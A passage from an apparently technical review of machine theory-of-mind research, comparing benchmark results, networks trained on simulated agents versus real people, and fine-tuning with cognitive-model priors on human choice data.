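*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, set a harder kind of test in the same year by training networks on separate parts of a task and testing them on combinations. The training set has 28,000 episodes in a two-dimensional gridworld, each with eight familiarisation trials and one test trial. In 10,000 of them an agent travels to a lone object, and in another 10,000 it repeatedly chooses between two objects right beside it. In 4,000 episodes a new agent takes over partway through, and in the last 4,000 the agent uses a key to remove a barrier around itself. In a test episode, the agent might have to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers, so the network must combine what it learned about travel and preference.

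Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet. Two learned by behaviour cloning (copying an agent's recorded actions), and the third learned to predict the next video frame. All three mastered the training tasks. On the preference test, however, the two networks with a recurrent component scored 48%, no better than guessing. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The other network scored 26%. The preferred object had stayed in roughly the same place during familiarisation, and this network had learned to predict the place.

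Later models did better on some tasks. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote down a model of the agent by hand. In their model each agent has a set of preferences over objects and an efficiency β, and it chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

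where Q(s, a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with *a*. An agent with a very large β always takes the cheapest route, and one with β = 0 moves at random. The model infers both β and the preferences from the eight familiarisation trials. It then rates a test trial as implausible if the agent's apparent goal or efficiency shifts sharply, or if the agent does something the model can hardly explain at all.

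*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and compared it with the earlier systems, including a video transformer that Hein and Diepold published in 2022. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order on six of the nine measures.

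| What the observer must predict | Recurrent video network (2021) | Video transformer (2022) | Li and colleagues' transformer (2024) | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Bayesian model (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 47.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| A preference belongs to one agent, not to a newcomer | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
| An efficient agent shortens its path when it can | 99.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
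| An inefficient agent may stay inefficient | 50.1 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
| The agent ignores the key if the barrier blocks nothing | 77.0 | 96.9 | 57.3 | 97.0 |
| The agent fetches the key only if the barrier blocks its goal | 62.5 | 82.1 | 21.4 | 99.7 |

The transformers learned that agents prefer objects to places, which the 2021 networks had not. But all the networks in the table remained at chance on linking a preference to a particular agent, which is the purpose of a character embedding. The result on inefficient agents matters most for applying these networks to people. In about 70% of pairs, the 2022 transformer's surprise score was higher when an agent it had seen take needless detours acted inefficiently than when an efficient agent did. A network with this bias would keep predicting the shortest route for a person who has shown that they don't take it.

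The labels "plausible" and "implausible" come from infant studies, most of which used live actors or animations with richer signs of life than moving shapes. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in *Cognition*, by a team that included the benchmark's authors, that has since compared infants with machines on six tasks using the benchmark's own displays. Gandhi and colleagues expected infants to need only the eight familiarisation videos, whereas networks need thousands of training episodes, though they noted that nobody had tested whether infants would also benefit from such training. Here too, people judge the simulated agents, and infants' looking times show what they expect a shape in a maze to do.

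### Several agents at once

Li and colleagues also wrote eight new tasks, each with 1,000 episodes, in which agents affect one another, and twelve training tasks to go with them. Their transformer learned to predict the next frame from the earlier ones and one familiarisation trial. Its scores on the new tasks were:

| Task | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| An agent copies the movements of one it has approached | 38.6 |
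| The same, where the movement could also be a route to an object | 50.2 |
| A self-moving shape pursues a particular object | 40.8 |
| A shape that something else pushes has no such goal | 53.5 |
| An agent that saw its object move looks in the new place | 97.5 |
| An agent that did not see the move looks in the old place | 2.4 |
| An agent approaches one that helped it | 60.7 |
| An agent avoids one that hindered it | 58.3 |

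These scores average 50.3%, almost exactly chance. The transformer predicted that the agent would go to the object's true location whether or not the agent had seen it move, so it was nearly always right on the true-belief task and nearly always wrong on the false-belief task. Testing only true beliefs would have made its understanding look near-perfect. Li and colleagues suggest that the transformer may not have learned that the screens in the scene limit what an agent can see.

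Other errors seem to have had similarly mundane causes. On the barrier tasks, the transformer predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock, probably because it had linked the fading to how many frames had passed. In the hindering task, it placed the agent in the wrong spot, probably because the agent always started near the top of the grid in training.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin tried to prevent such shortcuts in ToMnet-N, a case study that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) included in *ToM4AI 2025*. They left out the mental state net, made the network predict one action at a time, and generated more varied mazes with the Wave Function Collapse algorithm. Even so, they attributed its success on false-belief trials to patterns in the training data. The paper reports no scores and describes no test on which pattern recognition and belief inference would give different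 answers, so this explanation is more an interpretation than a measurement. The paired belief tasks provide stronger evidence, though they concern a different network.

### Meeting one kind of agent at a time

ToMnet trained on a mixture of agents, so every batch of examples could contain many kinds. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an observer meets different kinds one after another, as it might outside the laboratory. Their 32 simulated agents look for a key and a door in a preferred colour. The agents differ in which colour they prefer, how far they can see (four ranges) and how they search. Half wander at random, and the other half guess where an object is, go there and guess again.

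In the mixed condition, the observer trained on all 32 agents at once. In the sequential conditions, it trained on one combination of search method and range of vision at a time, for 30,000 iterations each, and never returned to earlier combinations. One sequence started with the guessing agents and the other with the wanderers. The observer then had to predict each agent's next action and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up. The accuracies below are for intentions, averaged over six runs.

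| Training | ToMnet, wandering agents | ToMnet, guessing agents | Trait-ToM, wandering agents | Trait-ToM, guessing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 88.1 | 75.9 | 91.0 | 82.1 |
| Guessing agents first | 53.2 | 53.4 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Wandering agents first | 36.6 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 54.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues proposed Trait-ToM, which uses its summary of an agent's past to generate some of the prediction net's weights, whereas ToMnet feeds that summary into a fixed prediction net. This change helped in every condition, most of all in the sequence that began with wandering agents, but it recovered only a small part of the performance lost in sequential training.

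The observers had trained on every combination at some stage, so no test agent was of an unfamiliar kind, but the order of training alone lowered ToMnet's accuracy by 20 to 50 points. Forgetting explains part of this, since ToMnet did worst on the wandering agents when they had come first. It also did badly on whichever group came last, perhaps because each group was introduced in four stages and the later stages displaced what ToMnet had learned in the earlier ones. This matters for Cuzzolin's principle that an observer should keep learning throughout its life, because an observer that simply trained on each new person in turn could lose accuracy on all the earlier ones.

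### Built-in structure or broader training

Researchers disagree about how to repair these failures. Ho and Griffiths suspect that an observer needs built-in assumptions about rational action. The best evidence for that view comes from hand-built models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model scored between 95% and 99.7% on every task of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and it learned each agent's character from eight short trials. BIPaCK's performance barely changed on scenes missing from its training. Shu and colleagues conclude only that a model needs a representation of how agents plan, whether learned or built in.

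The opposing view is that networks can acquire this structure from wider training populations and larger models. Results on AGENT offer some support for it, because ToMnet-G did better after training on three other scenarios than after training on the remaining trial types of a single scenario. The transformers' gains on the preference test also offer some support. Shu and colleagues themselves suggest pre-training on a wider variety of physical scenes. Li and colleagues recommend both built-in assumptions and more realistic training data, such as recordings from head cameras worn by infants.

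The most direct evidence that a network can generalize beyond its training comes from text. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained transformers on written versions of the Sally-Anne test that asked only where one character thinks an object is. They then tested the networks on nested beliefs, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks it is. With three possible containers, guessing would score 33%. The main network scored 56% to 79%, depending on the complexity of the story, and 46% to 69% with one more layer of nesting. Accuracy rose with network size, to above 80% in the largest network, which had 1.1 billion parameters.

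Wang and Wang call this spontaneous generalisation. But a question about a nested belief often has the same answer as one about a simple belief, so a comparison with guessing alone can't rule out that the network ignored part of the question. The stories also came from a generator, with no behaviour to observe and no people in them.

Large language models train on far more data than any of these networks, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the evidence for theory of mind in these models as mixed and find that the growing number of evaluations has not brought agreement. This is partly because of the tests. Soubki and Rambow, in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 recent studies and found that fewer than half checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit, and none of those that did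 found a language model performing better than people.

The hand-built models' high scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that the models can predict what people do. Li and colleagues point out that such models do well on synthetic benchmarks whose makers started from similar assumptions, and may do poorly in real situations those assumptions don't cover. In both AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, agents want objects and mostly take efficient routes to them, as the models assume.

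The inefficient agents are the main exception, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model handles them by inferring a low β. That is enough to pass, because the model only has to rate another detour as unsurprising, not predict which detour the agent will take. But a low β in this model means that the agent's moves are close to random. A person who takes a longer route every morning to pass a particular bakery is not moving at random, and a model that considers only the objects in the scene as possible goals would treat this regular habit as noise.

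## Networks trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

When a network is tested on real people, no simulator supplies the correct goal or belief. Researchers have to get it from another source, and any mistake in that source distorts the network's score. For example, a network might conclude that a person who takes a longer route to pass a bakery is wandering at random. Researchers can mark that answer wrong only if they know the bakery was the reason for the detour.

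### Where the answers come from

To test a network's inferences about what real people want or believe, researchers can assign people a goal, ask them directly, or have an observer judge this from their behavior. They can also test only the network's predictions of what people do next, which doesn't require knowing their goals or beliefs.

Experimenters usually assign a goal by awarding points for it, and they can assign knowledge by controlling what each player is told. *Learning Mental Models of Experts in a Simulated Search and Rescue Scenario* (Jena, 2021) describes a rescue game in which each player carried a device that beeped near rooms with untreated victims. The experimenters told only some players what the beep meant, which provided a label for what each player knew. The label is wrong for a player who forgot the explanation or who worked out the meaning without being told. A goal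 label can also be wrong, since a player may care more about seeing the whole building than about points.

In self-reports, people can describe things that nobody can assign to them, such as how much they value a friend. But people misremember, and they may give the answer that sounds best. Asking questions during a task can also change how people do it, while asking afterwards relies on their memory.

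Judges make errors, and a network can agree with them for the wrong reasons. In the food truck study, Baker and colleagues also tried to predict the judges' ratings from simple movement cues, such as whether the triangle moved towards a truck, using ten weights fitted to the ratings. This heuristic matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), but it matched the desire ratings less well (0.62 against 0.91). A network that agrees with the judges about beliefs may therefore have learned only movement cues. The heuristic also did worse than the full model on a harder question, where a second group of judges had to infer the locations of three food carts from an agent's search (0.61 against 0.91).

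Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) could measure how often judges were wrong because their agents were simulated. In their study, 198 people watched a reinforcement-learning agent in 20 mazes with four coloured objects. Each person then predicted the agent's first move and the object it would take in six new mazes. People were less accurate when the agent's preferred object was at least four steps further away than the nearest alternative, compared with when the difference was at most one step.

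The same study tested a cognitive model of an observer, based on a theory of how people make decisions from remembered experience. The model named the right object 60% of the time in the easy mazes and 35% in the hard ones, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any level of difficulty. This suggests that people were often wrong too, though it does not prove that they and the model were equally accurate.

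Part of the difficulty came from the agents, which sometimes took a nearer object by mistake in the hard mazes. Nguyen and Gonzalez scored predictions against the object the agent took, so a judge who had correctly worked out the agent's preference could be marked wrong. They also gave participants short theory-of-mind tests, with four questions on each of three skills, and found no significant correlation between these scores and accuracy in the mazes. Choosing judges who do well on such tests may not produce better labels.

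The safest label is the person's next action, which a game log records directly. But this label tests only prediction, and people with different preferences can make the same choices, as in the example with the default option.

### What to compare a score with

To calculate how much accuracy a network trained on simulated agents loses when it is applied to people, researchers also need its accuracy on new agents from the training population. For example, if it predicts those agents' choices correctly 90% of the time and people's choices 70% of the time, it has lost 20 percentage points.

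The network may score lower on real people because they are harder to predict than programs, so the drop alone doesn't show that the simulated agents were at fault. To find out, researchers can train the same network on recordings of some people and test it on others. If this version also scores 70%, the simulated agents were as useful for training as real people. If it scores 88%, training on simulated agents lowered the score by 18 points. Human recordings are usually scarce, so the version trained on people may do badly for lack of data, which would make the simulated agents look better than they are. The people in the test must also be new to the network, which may otherwise do well by recognising their habits.

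A hand-written model is another baseline, because it shows how much of the behaviour a researcher can predict from what they already know about the task. If a few rules reach 95% accuracy, a network that reaches 70% has done poorly, even if that is far above chance. Human observers show what people can infer from the same evidence, but only if they answer the same questions about the same moments as the network.

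### Rescuers in a damaged building

Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, ran a direct test that included comparisons with a hand-written model and human observers. In their view, neural theory of mind had previously been applied successfully only to machine agents.

The participants played rescuers in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The setting was an office building with 26 areas (rooms, corridors and elevators) and 20 injured victims. Five victims were badly hurt and might die without early treatment, and players earned more points for saving them. The players had the building's original floor plan, but collapsed walls, new openings and fires had changed the layout. Eight people each played three 15-minute missions, with different damage each time. Six of the 24 recordings were incomplete, which left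 18.

As a mission went on, the networks had to predict the next area the rescuer would enter and the rescuer's triage strategy, meaning the order in which the rescuer treats victims. A "selective" rescuer saves the badly injured first, and an "opportunistic" one treats whoever comes first. The strategy is hard to track because people change it. Jena's thesis, which covers the same experiment, gives the example of a rescuer who starts out opportunistic and becomes selective after seeing badly injured victims die.

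#### The simulated rescuers

Eighteen recordings are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so the researchers trained on hand-built simulated agents, called faux-human agents, that had some of the biases seen in people. According to Jena, each agent followed rules for one of the strategies and moved through a flat, simplified version of the building, where the researchers could vary the victims and the rubble.

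The first agents searched the building quickly and saved as many victims as they could. Jena notes that they acted optimally within their strategies, without the bursts of random or poor decisions that people show. Jain and colleagues expected real rescuers to behave differently, so they recorded a few people in a pilot study and built three of the habits they saw into the agents:

- The agents usually chose the best next subgoal, but sometimes a worse one, with probabilities from the same kind of formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for inefficient agents.
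- They planned a sequence of rooms, not individual steps.
- Over short distances they headed greedily for unexplored space, and over longer ones they followed a plan based on groups of connected areas.

The networks' training therefore drew on some human data. The results show how well networks do when trained on simulated agents already adjusted to resemble people in this task, but not how they would do with agents designed without observing people. Jain and colleagues give no score for networks trained on the unadjusted agents, so how much the three habits helped is unknown. They also don't say whether the people in the pilot study were among the eight whose recordings they used for testing.

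Jena explains that the researchers sorted behaviour into a few groups and found that individuals differed little from their group. The networks did not learn what was distinctive about each rescuer, whereas ToMnet uses a character embedding to learn this about each agent.

#### The results

The competing hand-written method, which Jain and colleagues call evidence accumulation, starts with equal probabilities and adjusts them as evidence appears. If a rescuer ignores a lightly injured victim, "selective" becomes more likely, and if the rescuer treats one on sight, "opportunistic" becomes more likely. To predict the next area, the rules use a map of which areas connect and the rescuer's distance from each neighbouring area, and they give lower probability to areas the rescuer has already visited. The human observers, 50 people recruited online, watched replays of the missions alongside a map.

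The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Observer | Triage strategy | Next area |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on faux-human agents | 70.74 | 66.98 |
| Hand-written evidence rules | 98.80 | 68.53 |
| Human observers | 65.50 | 58.20 |

On triage strategy, the network scored 28 points lower than the rules. Jain and colleagues regard the rules as an upper bound on what a network could achieve, since the rules contain all the relevant knowledge about the task. But the researchers don't explain how they determined each rescuer's true strategy. If they went by whether the rescuer passed over lightly injured victims, the rules would nearly restate the label, and their score of 98.80% would be unsurprising. Even then, the recordings would have contained enough information for an almost perfect score, and the network missed much of it.

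The score of 70.74% is also hard to judge by itself. Guessing at random between the two strategies gives 50%, but always naming the more common one could score higher, and Jain and colleagues don't report how often each occurred. They tried three versions of the recurrent network, which scored 63.03%, 67.44% and 70.74%, and used the best one for the main comparison. If they chose it by its score on the human recordings, as it seems they did, the figure is slightly inflated.

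The network was only 1.55 points behind the rules at predicting the next area a rescuer would visit. This is the study's most encouraging result, because the network had no map of the connections between areas and had to learn them from the sequences of areas that simulated rescuers visited. Jain and colleagues attribute the rules' modest score to randomness in people's choices of where to go next. If they are right, both methods were close to the limit of what can be predicted. But people may also follow patterns that neither the rules nor the simulated agents contained, and that only a network trained on many real rescuers could reveal.

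With 18 recordings from eight people, small differences in accuracy mean little. If each person counts equally, a 12-point change in accuracy for one person moves the average by 1.5 points, which is about the difference between the network and the rules. Jain and colleagues report no margins of error.

Both methods beat the human observers, but the observers took a different test. A mission contains around 300 decision points, such as the moment when a victim comes into view. That is too many for a person to label, so each observer watched 30 clips from one mission, ten for each type of decision point. The network and the rules made predictions at every relevant point. The network's leads of five and nine points over the observers could partly reflect which moments the researchers sampled.

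#### The missing baseline

Jain and colleagues don't report how well their networks predicted new faux-human agents, and Jena's thesis repeats the same scores without adding that number. Without it, we can't tell whether the 70.74% on real people reflects a weak network or poor transfer. If the network scored 72% on simulated rescuers, it lost almost nothing when applied to people, but if it scored 99%, it lost 28 points.

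A later chapter of the thesis tests triage networks on simulated rescuers, but it can't supply the missing number because those networks have a different design and choose among up to four strategies, such as treating victims only in order of severity. They were also trained and tested entirely on rule-based agents, with 100 simulated missions per strategy, so the chapter has no results on people's triage. It shows that a network pre-trained on a simpler version of the game needs fewer examples of a harder one.

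### A network trained on people in a similar game

The other missing comparison is with the same network trained on people. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022) provide the closest substitute in *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*. They trained a network on recordings of people in a similar Minecraft rescue. Each mission lasted ten minutes and took place in a building with 34 victims, ten of whom died after five minutes if untreated. The researchers had 66 missions at each of three difficulty levels. They split the missions into six parts and tested on each part after training on the other five.

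The network's first input was a record of the rescuer's last six moves, expressed as how much closer they had brought the rescuer to each victim or exit. Its second input was a table listing how many victims were left in each area of the building and whether the rescuer had been there. The network predicted where the rescuer was heading and whether the next victim treated would be badly or lightly injured. Zhang and colleagues tested the injury prediction only in the first five minutes, because after that only lightly injured victims remained.

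| Network trained on people | Current goal, % correct | Type of next victim, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recent positions only | 60.3–63.1 | 68.4–70.6 |
| Recent progress towards each goal, and current area | 62.5–65.3 | 68.8–73.2 |
| Recent progress and the table of areas | 67.8–72.1 | 88.0–90.1 |

The difference between the 88–90% in the last row and the 70.74% of Jain and colleagues may not be due to the simulated agents. One score is for predicting the type of the next victim and the other is for predicting a strategy, and the networks and buildings differed too. The networks in the two upper rows were trained on real people, yet without the table of areas they predicted the next victim correctly only about 70% of the time. Adding the table raised the score by 17 to 20 points. The network of Jain and colleagues may therefore have fallen short because of its input or how it stored the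 past, and training it on people might not have helped much.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how real rescuers differ from the agents in most theory-of-mind research. Their participants' moment-to-moment behavior often violated assumptions of rationality, but their choices of which rooms to visit looked more rational. This fits the results of Jain and colleagues, whose agents planned over rooms and whose network predicted the next room relatively well. A simulated population may therefore be good enough for coarse predictions but a poor guide to individual movements.

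### ToMnet+ and the friends on the screen

ToMnet+, one of the successors to ToMnet that Mao and colleagues reviewed, can look like a simulation-trained network that works on people, because its developers tested it on both simulated agents and people. Their 2020 experiment concerned social support. A simulated agent in a maze of 12 by 12 squares could walk to one of up to four "targets", which stood for friends or relatives. The agent weighed each target's reward against its distance. The developers created 30 such agents and ran each through 10,000 mazes. From an agent's behavior in one maze, ToMnet+ predicted which target the agent would approach in another, and it was right more than 80% of the time for every agent.

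Twelve people then played the same game. Each participant named four close friends or relatives and rated them on seven statements, such as whether the person could be counted on in need. The developers multiplied the average rating by 23/9, to put it on a similar scale to the number of steps across the maze, and used the result as that person's reward. A player who took seven steps to reach a friend worth 26 points scored 19. Two participants played twice with different friends, so there were 14 datasets, on which accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 81.6%.

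The developers trained a separate network for each simulated agent and each human dataset. They never tested a network on people after training it on simulated agents. The results show that the same design can learn to predict a person from that person's own past choices, but they provide no evidence about transfer from simulated agents to people. They also don't involve meta-learning in ToMnet's sense, since each network was trained on only one individual.

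The networks may have scored lower on people because they had less data, not because people were harder to predict. Each simulated agent supplied 10,000 mazes, while participants had to complete only 150, and accuracy rose with the number of mazes a participant had played. The test sets were also small, because the developers kept only a tenth of the examples for testing. A participant who supplied 150 examples would have 15 in the test set, each worth almost seven percentage points.

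The comparison with guessing is also too generous. The developers calculated the guessing rate by dividing 100% by the average number of targets in a maze. This underestimates the rate because a guess is always right in a maze with one target, and such mazes raise a guesser's success rate more than mazes with four targets lower it. If mazes with one, two, three and four targets are equally common, the average is 2.5 targets and the developers' method gives 40%. Someone who picks at random among the targets present would be right (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 52% of the time. Accuracy on all 14 datasets exceeded the developers' baseline, but the lowest, 50.0%, would fall just below 52%.

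The labels come from self-report, but the game turned them into assigned goals, because players saw each friend's reward on the screen and knew that their score depended on it. The developers acknowledge that participants may simply have tried to maximise points. If so, the network recovered the numbers the players saw, and whether those numbers reflect how the players treat their friends depends on how well the questionnaire measured this.

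To test transfer, researchers could train one network on many simulated agents, keep its weights fixed, and run it on the human recordings. They would then compare its score on those recordings with its score on new simulated agents and with the score of a network trained on other people.

### Simulated computer users

Research on human-computer interaction comes closer to this design. Its simulators model a person using a device, with parameters that describe the individual, such as how noisy their eyesight and hand movements are. The task is to infer these parameters from recorded behaviour. ToMnet's character net does something similar, but here the researcher decides in advance what each parameter means.

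In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) trained networks only on simulated users and then applied them to recordings of real ones. They used the kind of amortised inference that Schmitt and colleagues studied. Each simulated user is an agent that has learned by reinforcement learning to do the task as well as its limits allow, and the parameters the network infers describe those limits.

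They applied this method to three simulators from earlier publications.

| Task | Real users | What the network received | Examples of what it inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an item in a menu | 18 | Summary measures, such as average completion time | How long the eyes rest on each item |
| Pointing and clicking with a mouse | 20 | Cursor paths from many trials | Properties of the visual and motor systems |
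| Typing on a touchscreen | 1,057 | Key logs from an online typing experiment | How well the fingers move |

The networks of Moon and colleagues took a day or two to prepare and then tens of milliseconds per person. Researchers had mostly used approximate Bayesian computation, which is much slower. It runs the simulator repeatedly with different parameters and keeps those whose output resembles the person's record, which can take hours or days per person. In an earlier study of how people switch between tasks, it took 1.5 hours for each of 211 people. At that rate, processing the 1,057 typists would take about 66 days.

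Moon and colleagues also compared their networks' predictions with those of the slower method. Both methods start from the same simulator, so a large disagreement would reveal the kind of network error that Schmitt and colleagues call silent. But if the simulator is wrong about people, the two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, if some typists look at the keyboard far more than the simulator allows, both methods would have to account for the slow typing by changing a parameter that the simulator does contain, such as finger speed.

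The labelling problem is smaller here than in the rescue game. The task fixes the user's goal, so nobody has to infer whether a typist wants to type the sentence. The unknowns are the user's abilities, some of which instruments could measure independently. For example, an eye tracker records how long the eyes rest on a menu item, and researchers could compare that with the value a network infers from completion times. No instrument measures beliefs this way. Success with these tasks is therefore good evidence that a network trained on simulated people can give usable estimates for real ones when the simulator contains the main causes of their behaviour, but much weaker evidence about networks that must infer what someone wants.

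Speed also matters because an AI assistant has to make its inferences while the person is still working. Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023), in *Differentiable user models*, replace the slow cognitive simulator with a neural network that imitates it. They report that the network models users about as well as existing simulation-based methods and is fast enough for live use. In a menu-search task, it let an AI assistant use a cognitive model of the user during the interaction, which had previously required hours of computation. A network that imitates a simulator reproduces the simulator's errors about people and may add its own.

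In all of this work, the network accepts whatever record the person produces. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) train a system that also chooses what the person should do next. The system learns from simulated users which pointing tasks give the most information about a user's parameters. They demonstrate it on three pointing models of increasing complexity.

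Passive observation can't distinguish a person who prefers A from one who prefers B but accepts A as the default. A system that chooses its own tests could learn to change the default to tell them apart, provided its simulated users included both kinds of people. If every simulated user simply chose what they preferred, changing the default would have given the system no information during training, and it would not have learned to try it on real people.

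## Fine-tuning on a small amount of human data

Jain and colleagues trained their networks on faux-human agents and tested them on real rescuers without further training. Fine-tuning the networks on recordings of people first might have raised the scores. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on a smaller, more relevant dataset. The network learns the basics of the task from the simulated agents, such as that rescuers cannot walk through walls, so it needs the human data only to learn how people differ from those agents.

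The most informative measurements come from tasks close to theory of mind: choosing between gambles, playing a cooking game and playing chess. In all three, the network predicts people's actions, not their desires or beliefs.

### The procedure

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic method, which has four steps, counting the decision about when to stop.

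1. Generate a large amount of simulated behaviour. Bourgin and colleagues produced predicted choices for about 100,000 pairs of gambles.
2. Train a network on it until it predicts new simulated examples well. Its score at this point is the in-population baseline.
3. Keep the weights and continue training on the human data, with much smaller adjustments at each step. Bourgin and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of these adjustments, from 0.001 to 0.000001, because large adjustments can erase what the network has already learned. Researchers can also freeze the early layers, so that only the later ones change.
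4. Stop when the error on held-out people starts to rise. A network that trains for too long on a few recordings memorises them, and its predictions for everyone else get worse.

The final score needs a third group of people, since the researchers chose the stopping point to suit the second.

Recordings of people have no labels for goals or beliefs, so researchers can usually fine-tune only a network's action predictions. In a network like ToMnet, all the outputs share the same embeddings, so training on actions alone could change the belief predictions, with no labels to check them against. The network could also learn to predict that a person will accept the default option while still misjudging what that person prefers.

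### The starting weights as a prior

Fine-tuning usually ends before the network has fitted the human data perfectly, so the result depends on where it started. A single weight shows how. Suppose the human data favour the value w*, and the error near that value is roughly ½h(w − w*)². The number h is large when the human data say a lot about this weight and small when they say little. If training starts from w₀ and takes t steps with learning rate η, the weight ends at

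w = w* + (1 − ηh)ᵗ (w₀ − w*)

With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, a weight with h = 3 keeps about 5% of its original distance from w*, while a weight with h = 0.1 keeps about 90%. The network therefore follows the human data where they are informative and otherwise stays close to what it learned from the simulated agents. A Bayesian observer with a prior centred on w₀ would do much the same. The formula is only a rough guide to real networks, because they have many interacting weights.

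Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that a network with random weights tends to spread its probability over all the actions, so starting from one amounts to assuming that people act almost at random. They describe freezing a layer as being completely certain about that part of the network. Data can't revise that certainty, just as it can't raise a prior probability of zero. If the frozen layers discard the difference between a hesitant person and a lost one, no amount of human data will teach the later layers to distinguish them.

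Pretraining does the most harm where the simulated agents behaved unlike people and human data are scarce. Suppose simulated rescuers always walk past fires, and only one of 20 human recordings includes a fire. After fine-tuning, the network may predict people's ordinary movements well and still expect them to walk past fires. A network trained from random weights would be uncertain about fires, which could be better than being confidently wrong, as in the earlier example with the random agents.

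### Choices between gambles

Most people would rather have nothing for certain than a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 50% chance of losing it, although the two options are worth the same on average. Psychologists have described many ways that people's choices depart from maximizing expected value. A theory called BEAST combines an estimate of each gamble's expected value with four human tendencies, including assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues trained a network to imitate BEAST and then fine-tuned it on human choices from two prediction competitions.

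The network predicted the proportion of people who would choose the first gamble. The table gives its mean squared error, multiplied by 100.

| Method | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network, human data only | 7.39 | not given |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human data | 0.53 | 0.48 |

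An error of 7.39 means the predictions were typically off by about 27 percentage points, and an error of 0.53 means they were off by about 7. The fine-tuned network also predicted people more accurately than the theory that had generated its first training data, so a network can become more accurate than its simulator.

The competition test sets were small, with 30 problems in 2015 and 90 in 2018. Bourgin and colleagues showed that the measured error of BEAST varies considerably between samples of about 200 problems. They therefore collected a much larger dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. They held out 20% of the pairs for testing and trained on increasing shares of the rest, once from the BEAST weights and once from random weights. They repeated this with ten different splits.

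| Share of human training data | Approximate number of judgments | Error, pretrained start (× 100) | Error, random start (× 100) | Advantage of the pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,900 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 49,000 | | | 0.09 |
| 50% | 97,000 | | | 0.03 |
| 75% | 146,000 | | | 0.02 |
| 100% | 194,000 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.002 |

With the smallest amount of data, the pretrained network's predictions were typically off by about 13 percentage points, and those of the randomly initialized network by about 20. With 4% of the data, or about 8,000 judgments, the pretrained network had an error of 1.38, lower than the 1.41 that a random forest, the best of the other types of method, reached with the whole training set. With all the data, pretraining barely reduced the network's error, but the pretrained network still needed fewer passes through the data.

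These conditions favoured pretraining. The gambles in the large dataset came from the same generator as the simulated ones, and BEAST was designed to explain choices of this kind. Bourgin and colleagues also held out gambles rather than people, and predicted the average choice of about 16 participants per problem. The curve therefore shows how much data it takes to learn how people respond on average to new gambles, but not how much it takes to predict an individual's choices.

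### Arithmetic instead of a theory of people

BEAST contains a good deal of psychology. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, asked whether a network could do well without any. They trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations like those a rational agent would need to compare gambles, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They trained one version on equations whose probabilities and amounts were as common as they are in real life, and another on equations in which all values in the range were equally likely.

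Zhu and colleagues then froze every weight and used a logistic regression to predict human choices from the model's internal representations of the two options. This isn't fine-tuning in the usual sense, because the network doesn't change. They tested the method on gambles and on intertemporal choices, where people choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The table shows the percentage of variance in people's choices that each method explained on two datasets for each kind of choice.

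| Method | Gambles, large set | Gambles, small set | Soon or later, small set | Soon or later, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, realistic numbers | 70.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Arithmetic, evenly spread numbers | 69.3 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 96.1 |
| Realistic numbers, answers removed and signs scrambled | 61.4 | 33.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Untrained model | 21.0 | 28.4 | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Classical psychological model | 51.5 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 36.1 |
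| Neural network trained on the human choices | 82.7 | 97.8 | 60.6 | 94.0 |

The model trained on correct arithmetic explained people's choices far better than the untrained model. It also did better than the classical models, which were prospect theory for gambles and hyperbolic discounting for delayed payments. Using realistic numbers in the training problems helped much less than using correct answers, and on one dataset evenly spread numbers did slightly better than realistic ones.

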